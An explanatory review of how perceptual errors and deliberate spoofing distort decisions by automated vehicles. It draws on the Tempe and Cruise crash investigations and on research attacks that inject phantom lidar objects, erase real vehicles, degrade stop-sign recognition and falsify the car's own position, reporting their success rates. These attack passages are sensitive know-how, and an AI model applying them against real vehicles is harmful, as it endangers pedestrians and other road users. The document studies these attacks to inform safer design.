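# How perceptual errors and spoofing corrupt value-laden decisions in AI agents

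## From sensor readings to a choice

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it with little or no human direction. This information is its only contact with those surroundings, and it uses it to build a *world model*, its current picture of what is there, where it is and how it is moving. A perceptual error is a mismatch between this picture and the facts. Such errors can be accidental or come from *spoofing*, in which somebody deliberately gives the agent false evidence. Either way, the agent may then base a choice that affects people's safety or interests on a false picture.

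Most of the evidence on how perceptual errors and spoofing corrupt decisions concerns automated vehicles, which travel fast among strangers and whose engineers have described in detail how they work. A second body of evidence concerns agents built on language models, which act mainly on text and images.

A self-driving car is travelling along a wet road at dusk, and there is something ahead near the edge of the lane. It could be a person in a dark coat, a plastic bag, or spray from a lorry.

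### What each stage passes on

The usual design divides driving into stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The details below come mostly from Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation, and differ in other systems.

The car's sensors produce raw measurements. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures distance and speed even in bad weather. At this point the car has images and a cloud of points in space, but it has not yet identified anything in them as a person or a bag.

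The *perception system* turns the measurements into statements about objects, beginning with detection. A neural network proposes an object of a certain size at a certain place and gives the proposal a score. The first yes-or-no step is to keep only the proposals that reach a threshold score. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the threshold is 0.2 for one camera-based detector and 0.35 for the standard lidar detector. If the thing by the roadside scores 0.34 on the lidar detector, that detector drops it, but at 0.36 it would have gone forward as an object on almost the same evidence. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects but also lets through more that do not exist.

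Classification assigns each object a kind. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". A separate process can still catch an object that the detectors drop, because it picks out the lidar points of anything the car must avoid without needing a label. The design excludes water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags from this process, and in some configurations a further filter removes clusters of points caused by raindrops. These exclusions are sensible, since a car that braked for every splash would endanger whoever was behind it, but they could also remove a person who resembles a splash in the data.

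Tracking links detections from successive moments into a single object and estimates its velocity. Prediction then estimates where the object will go, usually over the next several seconds according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

Autoware's record for each object can include the probability that it exists and a confidence in its class, along with its position, motion, shape and predicted paths. Later stages often ignore these measures of uncertainty. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin et al., 2021) reports that forecasters typically receive only the most likely state of each object. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee et al., 2021) reports that they also use only the most probable class, so an object that is 45% likely to be a pedestrian, 30% a cyclist and 25% unknown is treated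 as a pedestrian. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic et al., 2026) found that most forecasters still leave out uncertainty from earlier stages.

The *planner* compares possible actions and picks one. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, one part generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed profile, and another selects among them. Planning modules also apply more yes-or-no tests. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, describes one such module, *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*. Its stopping rule applies to an object only if the object's type is on a list and it is close enough to the car's path. If an obstacle vanishes from the data, the module retains it for a set time to guard against flickering detections. If stopping in time would require braking harder than a set limit, the module cancels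 the stop, because it is not designed for emergencies. Autoware's *obstacle cruise planner*, which adjusts the car's speed to traffic, tests only the most likely predicted path of an object outside the car's own path. A vehicle with a 60% chance of staying in its lane and a 40% chance of cutting in is therefore treated as staying. Control, the last stage, turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

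The errors from this rounding compound. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. If the car rounds each estimate up to a certainty, its planner will act as if a pedestrian is about to run into the road and there is a free lane to swerve into. If the probabilities can be multiplied, all three assumptions are true together only about 62% of the time.

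### Errors, confidence and calibration

A *false positive* is a report of an object that is not there, such as a pedestrian where there is only spray. A *false negative* is a missed object. In a *misclassification*, the system detects an object but mistakes its kind, such as recording the person in the dark coat as a bag. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds position errors and identity errors, as when a tracker swaps two people, and notes that all of these can carry over into prediction. Yet *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that designers of driving policies usually assume ideal perception. Spoofing can produce the same mistakes, but *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points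 out that researchers rarely establish how the vehicle would respond.

*Confidence* is the number a system attaches to a statement to show how likely it is to be true. *Calibration* is how well that number matches actual frequency. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the things it calls 80% likely are true. The lidar detector's 0.34 means a 34% chance only if the detector is calibrated. Calibration is also different from accuracy. If three in ten roadside objects were people, a detector that gave "30% person" for every object would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish people from other objects.

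Shah and colleagues tried to measure how much this affects driving. They paired one planner with two forecasting models of nearly the same design, of which only one, HAICU, takes class probabilities as an input. In simulated traffic, with forecasts eight seconds ahead, the car scored 0.79 on the benchmark's overall measure with HAICU and 0.55 with the other model. However, the test data contained no class probabilities, so the gain cannot come from passing them along during the test. Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to better-calibrated forecasts, and HAICU did assign more probability to what happened, even though its single best guesses were less accurate. But their direct measure of calibration error was equal for the two models on that data, and a crude baseline that assumed every vehicle would keep its velocity scored 0.72. The experiment gives some reason to think that a planner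 can gain more from a realistic spread of possibilities than from a more accurate best guess, but it does not isolate calibration as the cause.

### Uncertainty about facts and about values

*Factual uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is the case or what an action will cause, such as whether an object at the roadside is a person and whether she will step out. *Model uncertainty* is the part of this that comes from the limits of the agent's training. Machine-learning papers often reserve the word "epistemic" for this part. For example, a detector trained mostly on daylight images may be unreliable at dusk, and training it on more dusk images would help. More images would not remove the uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step out when she has not yet decided.

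The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines *moral uncertainty* as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. Suppose the car's designers knew the exact chances that hard braking would injure a passenger and that it would save a pedestrian. They could still be unsure how much risk to the passenger is acceptable for the pedestrian's sake, and better sensors would not resolve that uncertainty.

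The same entry discusses a case from the philosopher Jackson that shows why a decision has to take factual uncertainty into account. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She should plainly prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. The car at dusk faces a similar choice. It should stop if the thing in its path is certainly a person and carry on if it is certainly a bag. Slowing down somewhat is ideal in neither case, but may well be right while the car is uncertain. A planner that receives only "person" or "bag" has no basis for choosing to slow down.

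### Why ordinary driving involves values

One standard way to weigh such options is by *expected harm*, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad it would be. (The vehicle literature often calls this risk.) Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car behind a truck could change lanes to get a view of the traffic light. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian during the move a badness of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%:

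0.00001 × 100,000 = 1

Losing the information from a camera's present position has a badness of 10 and a probability of 10%, so the product is also 1. These figures are only illustrations. The probability is a claim about the world, while the 100,000 is a value judgement, and the product alone does not show whether either is wrong.

Public discussion of vehicle ethics has focused on unavoidable crashes like the one in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Goodall thinks this focus is too narrow. Lane position, following distance and the room left for a pedestrian all carry some risk of a crash, and once software sets them, any imbalance in that risk leads to actual crashes. He discusses another patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car keeps nearer to the small car, presumably because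 hitting it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked. This is a *value trade-off*, a weighing of one good or one person's interest against another, even though no one faces a dramatic dilemma.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, give the example of a crosswalk with limited visibility, where slowing down delays traffic to protect a pedestrian who may not be there. A human driver decides case by case, but a manufacturer has to decide for every vehicle at once. They also interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing, while its passenger has to reach a meeting on time. The experts consistently put safety first but thought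 circumstances could override the traffic rule.

All of these choices depend on what the perception system reports. To choose to leave room for a pedestrian, a vehicle must have the pedestrian in its world model under the right label. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* (2020) therefore counts machine perception and classification among the ethical issues more pressing than trolley cases.

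### Stages or a single network

A staged system records the label, the forecast and the chosen path separately, so engineers can check them in order after a failure. Kapse counts this as one of the design's main advantages. However, the system loses information each time one stage passes its output to the next. Detection typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding context, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that planners may work from abstractions that discard information in the original sensor stream. Early mistakes also affect later stages. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

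A system trained *end to end* learns the mapping from sensor data to driving as a single task. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that turned camera and laser images into steering directions. Some more recent methods, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), omit the perception and prediction steps. A car that uses such a method may not record anywhere that it identified an object as a bag. If the car passes too close to the person in the dark coat, an investigator cannot simply look up whether the network failed to detect her or gave her safety too little weight. The network may not even separate detecting her from weighing her safety.

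Many current end-to-end systems are less opaque than this. Guan and colleagues stress that these systems keep intermediate structure, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects, though training shapes that structure around the final driving task. Such systems can keep information that an interface of boxes and labels would lose. But when the whole system is trained together, it is hard to tell which part caused a failure, and a correct intermediate picture does not guarantee a safe action. Some systems also produce an explanation in words, which helps an investigator only if it accurately describes how the system produced the trajectory.

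Suppose the car at dusk does not slow down and hits someone. The perception system may have given almost no sign of a person. The planner may have had an accurate probability that she was there, but its settings gave too much weight to a smooth ride and too little to her safety. Or the estimate and the weights may both have been reasonable, but a cut-off between them converted a one-in-three chance that she was there into "no person". Each of these faults needs a different repair, so when an ethically weighty choice goes wrong, we need to know whether the error was in the belief, the weighing, or the step between them.

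## Perceptual errors without an attacker

Investigators have published detailed records of two accidents in which an automated car misread a scene and harmed a pedestrian. Nobody had tampered with the sensors or the street. In each case, the software got something wrong about the pedestrian, and rules that engineers had written in advance turned that error into the action that hurt her.

### Tempe, 2018

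On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone for most of the six seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the system's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

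The system's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
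| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

These forecasts resulted from how the software used labels. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. A new label therefore usually reset the forecast to "standing still", and if the label lasted a moment longer, the forecast changed to "moving along the next lane". Neither forecast fit a woman walking steadily across the road. Her past positions would have shown her approaching the car's lane, whatever label the software gave her.

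The label "pedestrian" might have helped, since the software could predict that someone it continuously recognised as a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software never applied that label here because its design made no provision for jaywalkers.

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a correct forecast within the first three and a half seconds after detection would have left enough time to stop.

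The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber defined any such situation as an emergency, in which the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the crash, not merely to make an impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent this crash, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

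These settings contain a value trade-off, although they look like a technical filter against noise. They favoured a smooth ride with few needless stops over a quick response to real danger. Fewer needless stops also protect the traffic behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though needless braking may not have been the cause. The delay can be defended on those grounds if an alert person is ready to brake. The refusal to brake hard after the delay is harder to defend, because an alarm that persisted through a second of checking was less likely to be false, and braking could still have reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

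Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

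The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber corrected how the software estimates an object's path by keeping the object's past positions when its label changes. Uber also changed how the software weighs its options, allowing it to brake as hard as permitted to soften an unavoidable impact.

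### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation and published it with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy (Cruise, 2024).

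The car's perception system tracked the pedestrian for about 35 seconds and labelled her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The planner checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the car's path, but not whether they would collide with each other, although its own forecasts were consistent with such a collision. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, when it detected something in the space ahead.

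Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid the pedestrian and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that by Exponent's calculation, braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly or anticipate the danger. Koopman thinks it was fair to expect anticipation, since the car had tracked her as she stopped in traffic and was hit a few feet away.

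The second movement, which dragged her along the road, had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was low on the ground, and the lidar sensors used for this could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software got her position wrong and recorded a side impact.

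This mattered because the two kinds of impact called for different *fallback manoeuvres*, the actions a vehicle takes when its software determines that it cannot safely continue. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software directed the car to stop in the outermost lane, away from active traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after halting.

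The car reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The software stopped the car because the wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which it treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman suffered severe injuries.

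If another car had only scraped the side, pulling out of traffic might well have been right, both for passengers and for the drivers behind. The rule was dangerous because it made the car act on the recorded side impact without allowing for the chance that the record was wrong. Koopman argues that the car's information was enough to suggest it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, and that it should at least have waited for remote staff to approve before moving. Exponent likewise wrote that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Waiting in a live lane has drawbacks, but they are easier to accept than the risk of dragging someone.

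When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, so its failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the decision to pull over. Uber's software had instead treated an unknown object as stationary and relevant only if it was directly in the car's path. Cruise's default was more cautious, but it protected against uncertainty about what the car had hit, and the software's error was about the woman's location.

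Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and stated that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

### Newer cases

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed US crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and Californian reports of automated driving systems disengaging. It identified perception and classification errors as the main types of technical failure.

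In June 2026 Waymo, the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and several cars in San Francisco and Phoenix drove into closed areas. The cars treated closed roads as open. Waymo also suspended its freeway service (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). A month later Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026).

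A system may also misjudge how reliable its own perception is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair, and it is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is examining whether it fails to do so. The agency linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. In several, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency found that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla's analysis indicated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation began after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian.

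NHTSA's documents so far contain no finding of a defect, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still gathering evidence in July 2026. But the suspected fault is serious because, as the Tempe crash showed, a human can catch a perception system's mistakes only while paying attention. A driver who gets no warning has less reason to look up.

### How common the failures are

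A collection of accidents doesn't show how often automated cars crash compared with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) made that comparison for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies must report many minor incidents that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read descriptions of driverless-car crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They then compared the rate of those crashes per million miles with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

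Waymo's driverless cars had a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The last figure is relevant to the trade-off in Uber's design. If Waymo had reduced missed dangers only by constantly braking for hazards that weren't there, we would expect its cars to be rear-ended more often than human drivers.

The result applies only to the Waymo vehicles studied, and it depends on human judgement about which incidents count and partly on Waymo's own mileage data. It also covers crashes of every cause, so it does not isolate perceptual errors. But it is good evidence that a car can make the kinds of mistake described above and still crash less often than human drivers do.

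A system can perform well on average and still have a rare, severe fault. The October 2023 collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Cruise estimated that the fault in its collision software would cause a dangerous event at most about once in ten million miles, so its cars could easily have driven five million miles without revealing it.

### Who bears the errors

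An average also conceals who gets missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pedestrian in ten is a child, and that a detector misses 0.5% of adults and 5.5% of children:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

The detector misses only 1% of pedestrians overall, but it is eleven times as likely to miss a child as an adult. Real detectors could have such a gap because a child is a smaller target for the sensors than an adult at the same distance. Detection may also differ between other groups. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2019 that reported significant differences in pedestrian detection by gender or race. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, so that research is a reason to test current systems for such gaps, but it is weak evidence of how large the gaps are now.

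The two accidents also show how design assumptions can leave some people less protected than others. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalks to the crash site were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other, so pedestrians had an obvious reason to cross elsewhere. The Cruise fault affected pedestrians low on the ground in front of the car. They include people who have just fallen or been hit by another vehicle, who are among the least able to get out of the way.

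Such differences are an ethical matter even when the average error is low. Human drivers' lapses differ from one driver to the next, but a fleet runs the same software in every car, so a person it tends to miss faces the same weakness at every crossing. She probably does not know about this risk and has not agreed to it, and the passengers who gain from a smoother ride are mostly other people. Even if the planner gives everyone's safety equal weight, that does not help a person the car has not detected.

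One reply is that nobody can reasonably complain if automated cars make even the worst-protected group safer than human drivers would. This has some force, though a group might still object if a modest change, such as a lower detection threshold, would remove most of its extra risk. The reply also requires separate evidence for each group. Teoh and colleagues report crashes per mile driven by the vehicles, so their figures cannot show whether children, or people crossing away from a crosswalk, benefit equally.

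## Attacks on vehicle perception and what they have shown

The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco each depended on an unlucky combination of circumstances, but someone who wants a car to misread a scene can arrange such circumstances. *Spoofing* is deliberately giving an agent false evidence so that its world model becomes wrong. The attacker changes the evidence and leaves the agent alone, so a spoofed car's sensors and software may all be working as designed. A hacker who rewrites a car's software is therefore not spoofing it. Neither is a vandal who sprays paint on a stop sign for fun, even if a passing car fails to recognise the sign, because the vandal did not intend to mislead the car.

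Average error rates are a poor guide to how likely a spoofed car is to do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and that in one of every 1,000 misses the pedestrian is in the car's path and a later detection would come too late. Harmful misses then happen by accident once in ten million encounters. An attacker chooses the place and the moment, so every miss he causes can be harmful. If his method works one time in twenty, each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a harmful miss, however low the average error rate is. The overall risk depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, and we can learn little about either from millions of miles driven without attackers.

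An attack can fool a single detector in a laboratory without making a car brake, swerve or drive on when it should not. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (security researchers' abbreviation for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They used expert judgement to trace how far each false reading would pass through a vehicle's software, and they stress that a false reading matters only if it persists through the later stages and changes what the vehicle does. The published attacks mostly try to cause one of four errors: the vehicle detects an object that is not there, misses a real one, mistakes one kind of object for another, or miscalculates its own position.

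### Objects that are not there

Fooling a sensor is easier than fooling the software that interprets its data. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replayed false laser data to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo never reported an obstacle in these first experiments, because a real vehicle produces many more points, over a much wider angle, than the false data contained. Later attacks overcame this limitation. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack published in 2023 produced false detections 51% to 98% of the time on two older-generation detectors.

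ATLAS itself tested newer detectors. It inserted simulated phantom vehicles into the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of sensor recordings from real driving, and ran nine detectors on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. A detector counted as fooled when it reported an object whose box closely matched the phantom's. Depending on the detector and the type of phantom, 7% to 54% of the phantoms fooled the detector. The detector with the highest rate scored 74.4 on a standard accuracy measure without phantoms. It still scored 74.1 with them, presumably because they were few among the many real vehicles, so a developer who watched only the average score would have noticed almost no change.

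Passing the detector's confidence on to the planner would not have solved the problem. For most detectors and types of phantom, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. Calibration does not protect against this, because it holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. If an attacker supplies the objects, all of those to which a detector assigns 70% confidence could be fake.

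ATLAS tested detectors on their own, so it does not show what a car would have done. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used an experimental vehicle running the full Autoware system. False laser data led the vehicle to detect objects that did not exist and to make an emergency stop. Zhang, Panse and colleagues describe a similar result from *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which studied attacks on fast-moving and distant vehicles and showed that a phantom obstacle could trigger emergency braking. An emergency stop would be the right response to a real obstacle, so such an attack can succeed even against a planner whose priorities are entirely sound.

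### Objects that vanish

The ATLAS researchers also simulated the opposite attack, which makes a real vehicle disappear from the laser data. In the harshest setting, the nine detectors missed 94% to 100% of the targeted vehicles. A real attacker would probably achieve lower rates, because the researchers counted only the moments when the simulated attack took effect. They also counted a vehicle as missed if the detector reported it slightly out of place, although a planner might still have braked for it.

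Detectors that resisted one of the two attacks well tended to resist the other poorly. The table shows results for the most convincing stationary phantoms and for a weaker version of the vanishing attack.

| Detectors | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Five that use one laser scan at a time | 32% to 37% | 68% to 77% |
| Four that combine several scans | 45% to 54% | 50% to 59% |

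The detectors that combine scans mostly score better on ordinary data, so a developer who picks the most accurate detector may also pick one that accepts more phantoms. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common training practice, pasting recorded vehicles into other scenes to provide more examples, which may teach a detector that inserted vehicles are normal. Their evidence is indirect. When they added a form of memory to one detector, it missed fewer hidden vehicles in all six settings but accepted more phantoms in five. This suggests that memory alone does not stop a detector from accepting phantoms, but it does not establish that the pasted vehicles are the cause.

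The choice between such detectors also affects who is at risk. An earlier review with the same short title, *SoK* (2022), describes the likely consequences of each attack. A phantom can make the car brake hard, which may injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision, or it can hold the car at a green light and block traffic. If an attack hides a real object, the car may drive into it, endangering whoever is ahead.

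Sato and colleagues provide evidence that the vanishing attack works outside a simulator. According to ATLAS, they could erase every laser return from a vehicle some distance away. The attack did not work on every scan, and its success varied with distance.

### Objects of the wrong kind

A car can also detect an object but fail to recognise what it is. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and averaged five vision models' confidence that the object was a stop sign. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 while the car could still stop comfortably, about 26 metres before the sign on a dry road.

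The models passed easily with an ordinary sign in clear weather. When the researchers altered the sign's appearance but kept the weather clear, average confidence started at around 0.65, fell to about 0.15, and had recovered only to about 0.40 at the stopping distance. The five models largely agreed with one another when confidence was lowest, so a safeguard that looks for disagreement between models would have missed the problem.

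When the researchers combined the altered sign with severe sun glare, confidence was again unstable, and they judged the approach unsafe. Denser fog lowered confidence whether the sign was fully visible or partly covered. In the rain, a car also has to recognise the sign from about twice as far away. By the researchers' formula, a driver who takes one second to react needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

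In the same study, an ordinary sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance in clear weather produced a worse result than the deliberately altered sign. Average confidence at the stopping distance was close to zero, compared with 0.40 for the altered sign. Studies of attacks need comparisons like this one, because if a system fails when a parked ambulance partly hides a sign, much of its weakness has nothing to do with attackers.

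The experiment measured recognition, and the simulated car kept a constant speed whatever the models reported. The models had also learned from general photographs instead of driving data, and the researchers chose the 0.75 threshold for this one scenario. A few tests with a real vehicle showed recognition getting worse in the same way, but they were far less extensive. (Signs can also mislead through their wording, if a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, reads them.)

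A wrong label can also disrupt tracking and prediction after detection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran a small experiment on recordings from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, in which the label of a nearby car switched between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracking software treated the motorcycle as a new object and eventually discarded the car's track. The new track was too short for a forecast, so the software stopped predicting where the car would go. Uber's software lost the Tempe pedestrian's past positions in much the same way, without any attacker. Whether this happens in another system depends on how its tracker uses labels.

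### A wrong position for the car itself

A car can identify everything around it correctly and still have a false world model if it is wrong about where it is. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked three popular methods for working out a vehicle's position from laser data, in simulation and on real ground vehicles. In the real-world tests, all three methods produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A car needs to drift only 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, to touch the lane marking, so a vehicle that steered by the false position could easily leave its lane.

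However, Nagata and colleagues assumed a vehicle that follows a fixed route and finds its position by laser alone. Self-driving cars usually combine several sources, such as satellite positioning, motion sensors and detailed maps, so a false reading from one may conflict with the others. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. In earlier work cited by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Shen and colleagues caused off-road deviations in a system that combined sources.

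Even a position error too small to take the car out of its lane can affect a decision, because the software uses the car's estimated position to locate everything else. In another small experiment on the nuScenes recordings, Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre. Although the detection and tracking software worked correctly, all the other vehicles then appeared in the wrong places, and in one case the car's software wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

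### What the later stages absorb and pass on

Tracking filters out many brief errors. The tracker usually keeps a real vehicle that drops out of a single scan, so an attacker has to hide the vehicle repeatedly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that sustaining a forecasting error over six successive frames proved much harder than causing it once. But trackers also fill gaps between false detections. If a phantom object appears often enough, the tracker can report it as continuously present, and later stages have no sign that it flickered.

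The ATLAS results show how quickly such errors can appear and disappear. One detector combines the four most recent scans. Its miss rate rose from zero to about 47% when the attack removed a vehicle from only the newest scan, and reached about 90% once all four scans lacked the vehicle. After a single clean scan, the miss rate fell to about 15%, although the other three scans were still corrupt. The detector relies heavily on the newest scan, which lets it recover quickly but also means that one corrupt scan can cause many misses.

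Prediction can make a perceptual error worse by projecting it into the future, so that a car forecasts a collision with a false object at a moderate distance. This matters because a false object usually has to seem close to make a car brake hard, and sensors record close objects in more detail, which makes them difficult to fake.

Complete driving systems also contain safeguards that researchers' simplified versions leave out. In one physical test, objects placed around a parked car disturbed the laser data, and the software predicted that the car would move, causing unnecessary hard braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo, a complete driving system, would not have made this error because it does not predict the movement of stationary objects. Apollo also smooths an object's path before making a prediction, and it uses a type of prediction model that earlier attacks had fooled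 only in certain situations.

*Sensor fusion*, which combines data from different kinds of sensor, is another obstacle for attackers. If a vehicle vanishes from the laser data, the camera may still show it. Yet Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning and found that researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 results may overstate the danger to cars that combine sensors.

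Fusion does not always help, though. One of the nine detectors in ATLAS used camera images as well as laser data. The attacks changed only the laser data, so the phantoms did not appear in the images, but this detector still accepted 37% of the most convincing stationary ones, about as many as the detectors that used a single laser scan and no camera. A second sensor protects a car only if the software gives enough weight to conflicts between the two sensors' data. Fusion can also fail when the sensors are not synchronized. In a test by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the combined system missed a vehicle ten metres ahead when laser data lagged behind the camera.

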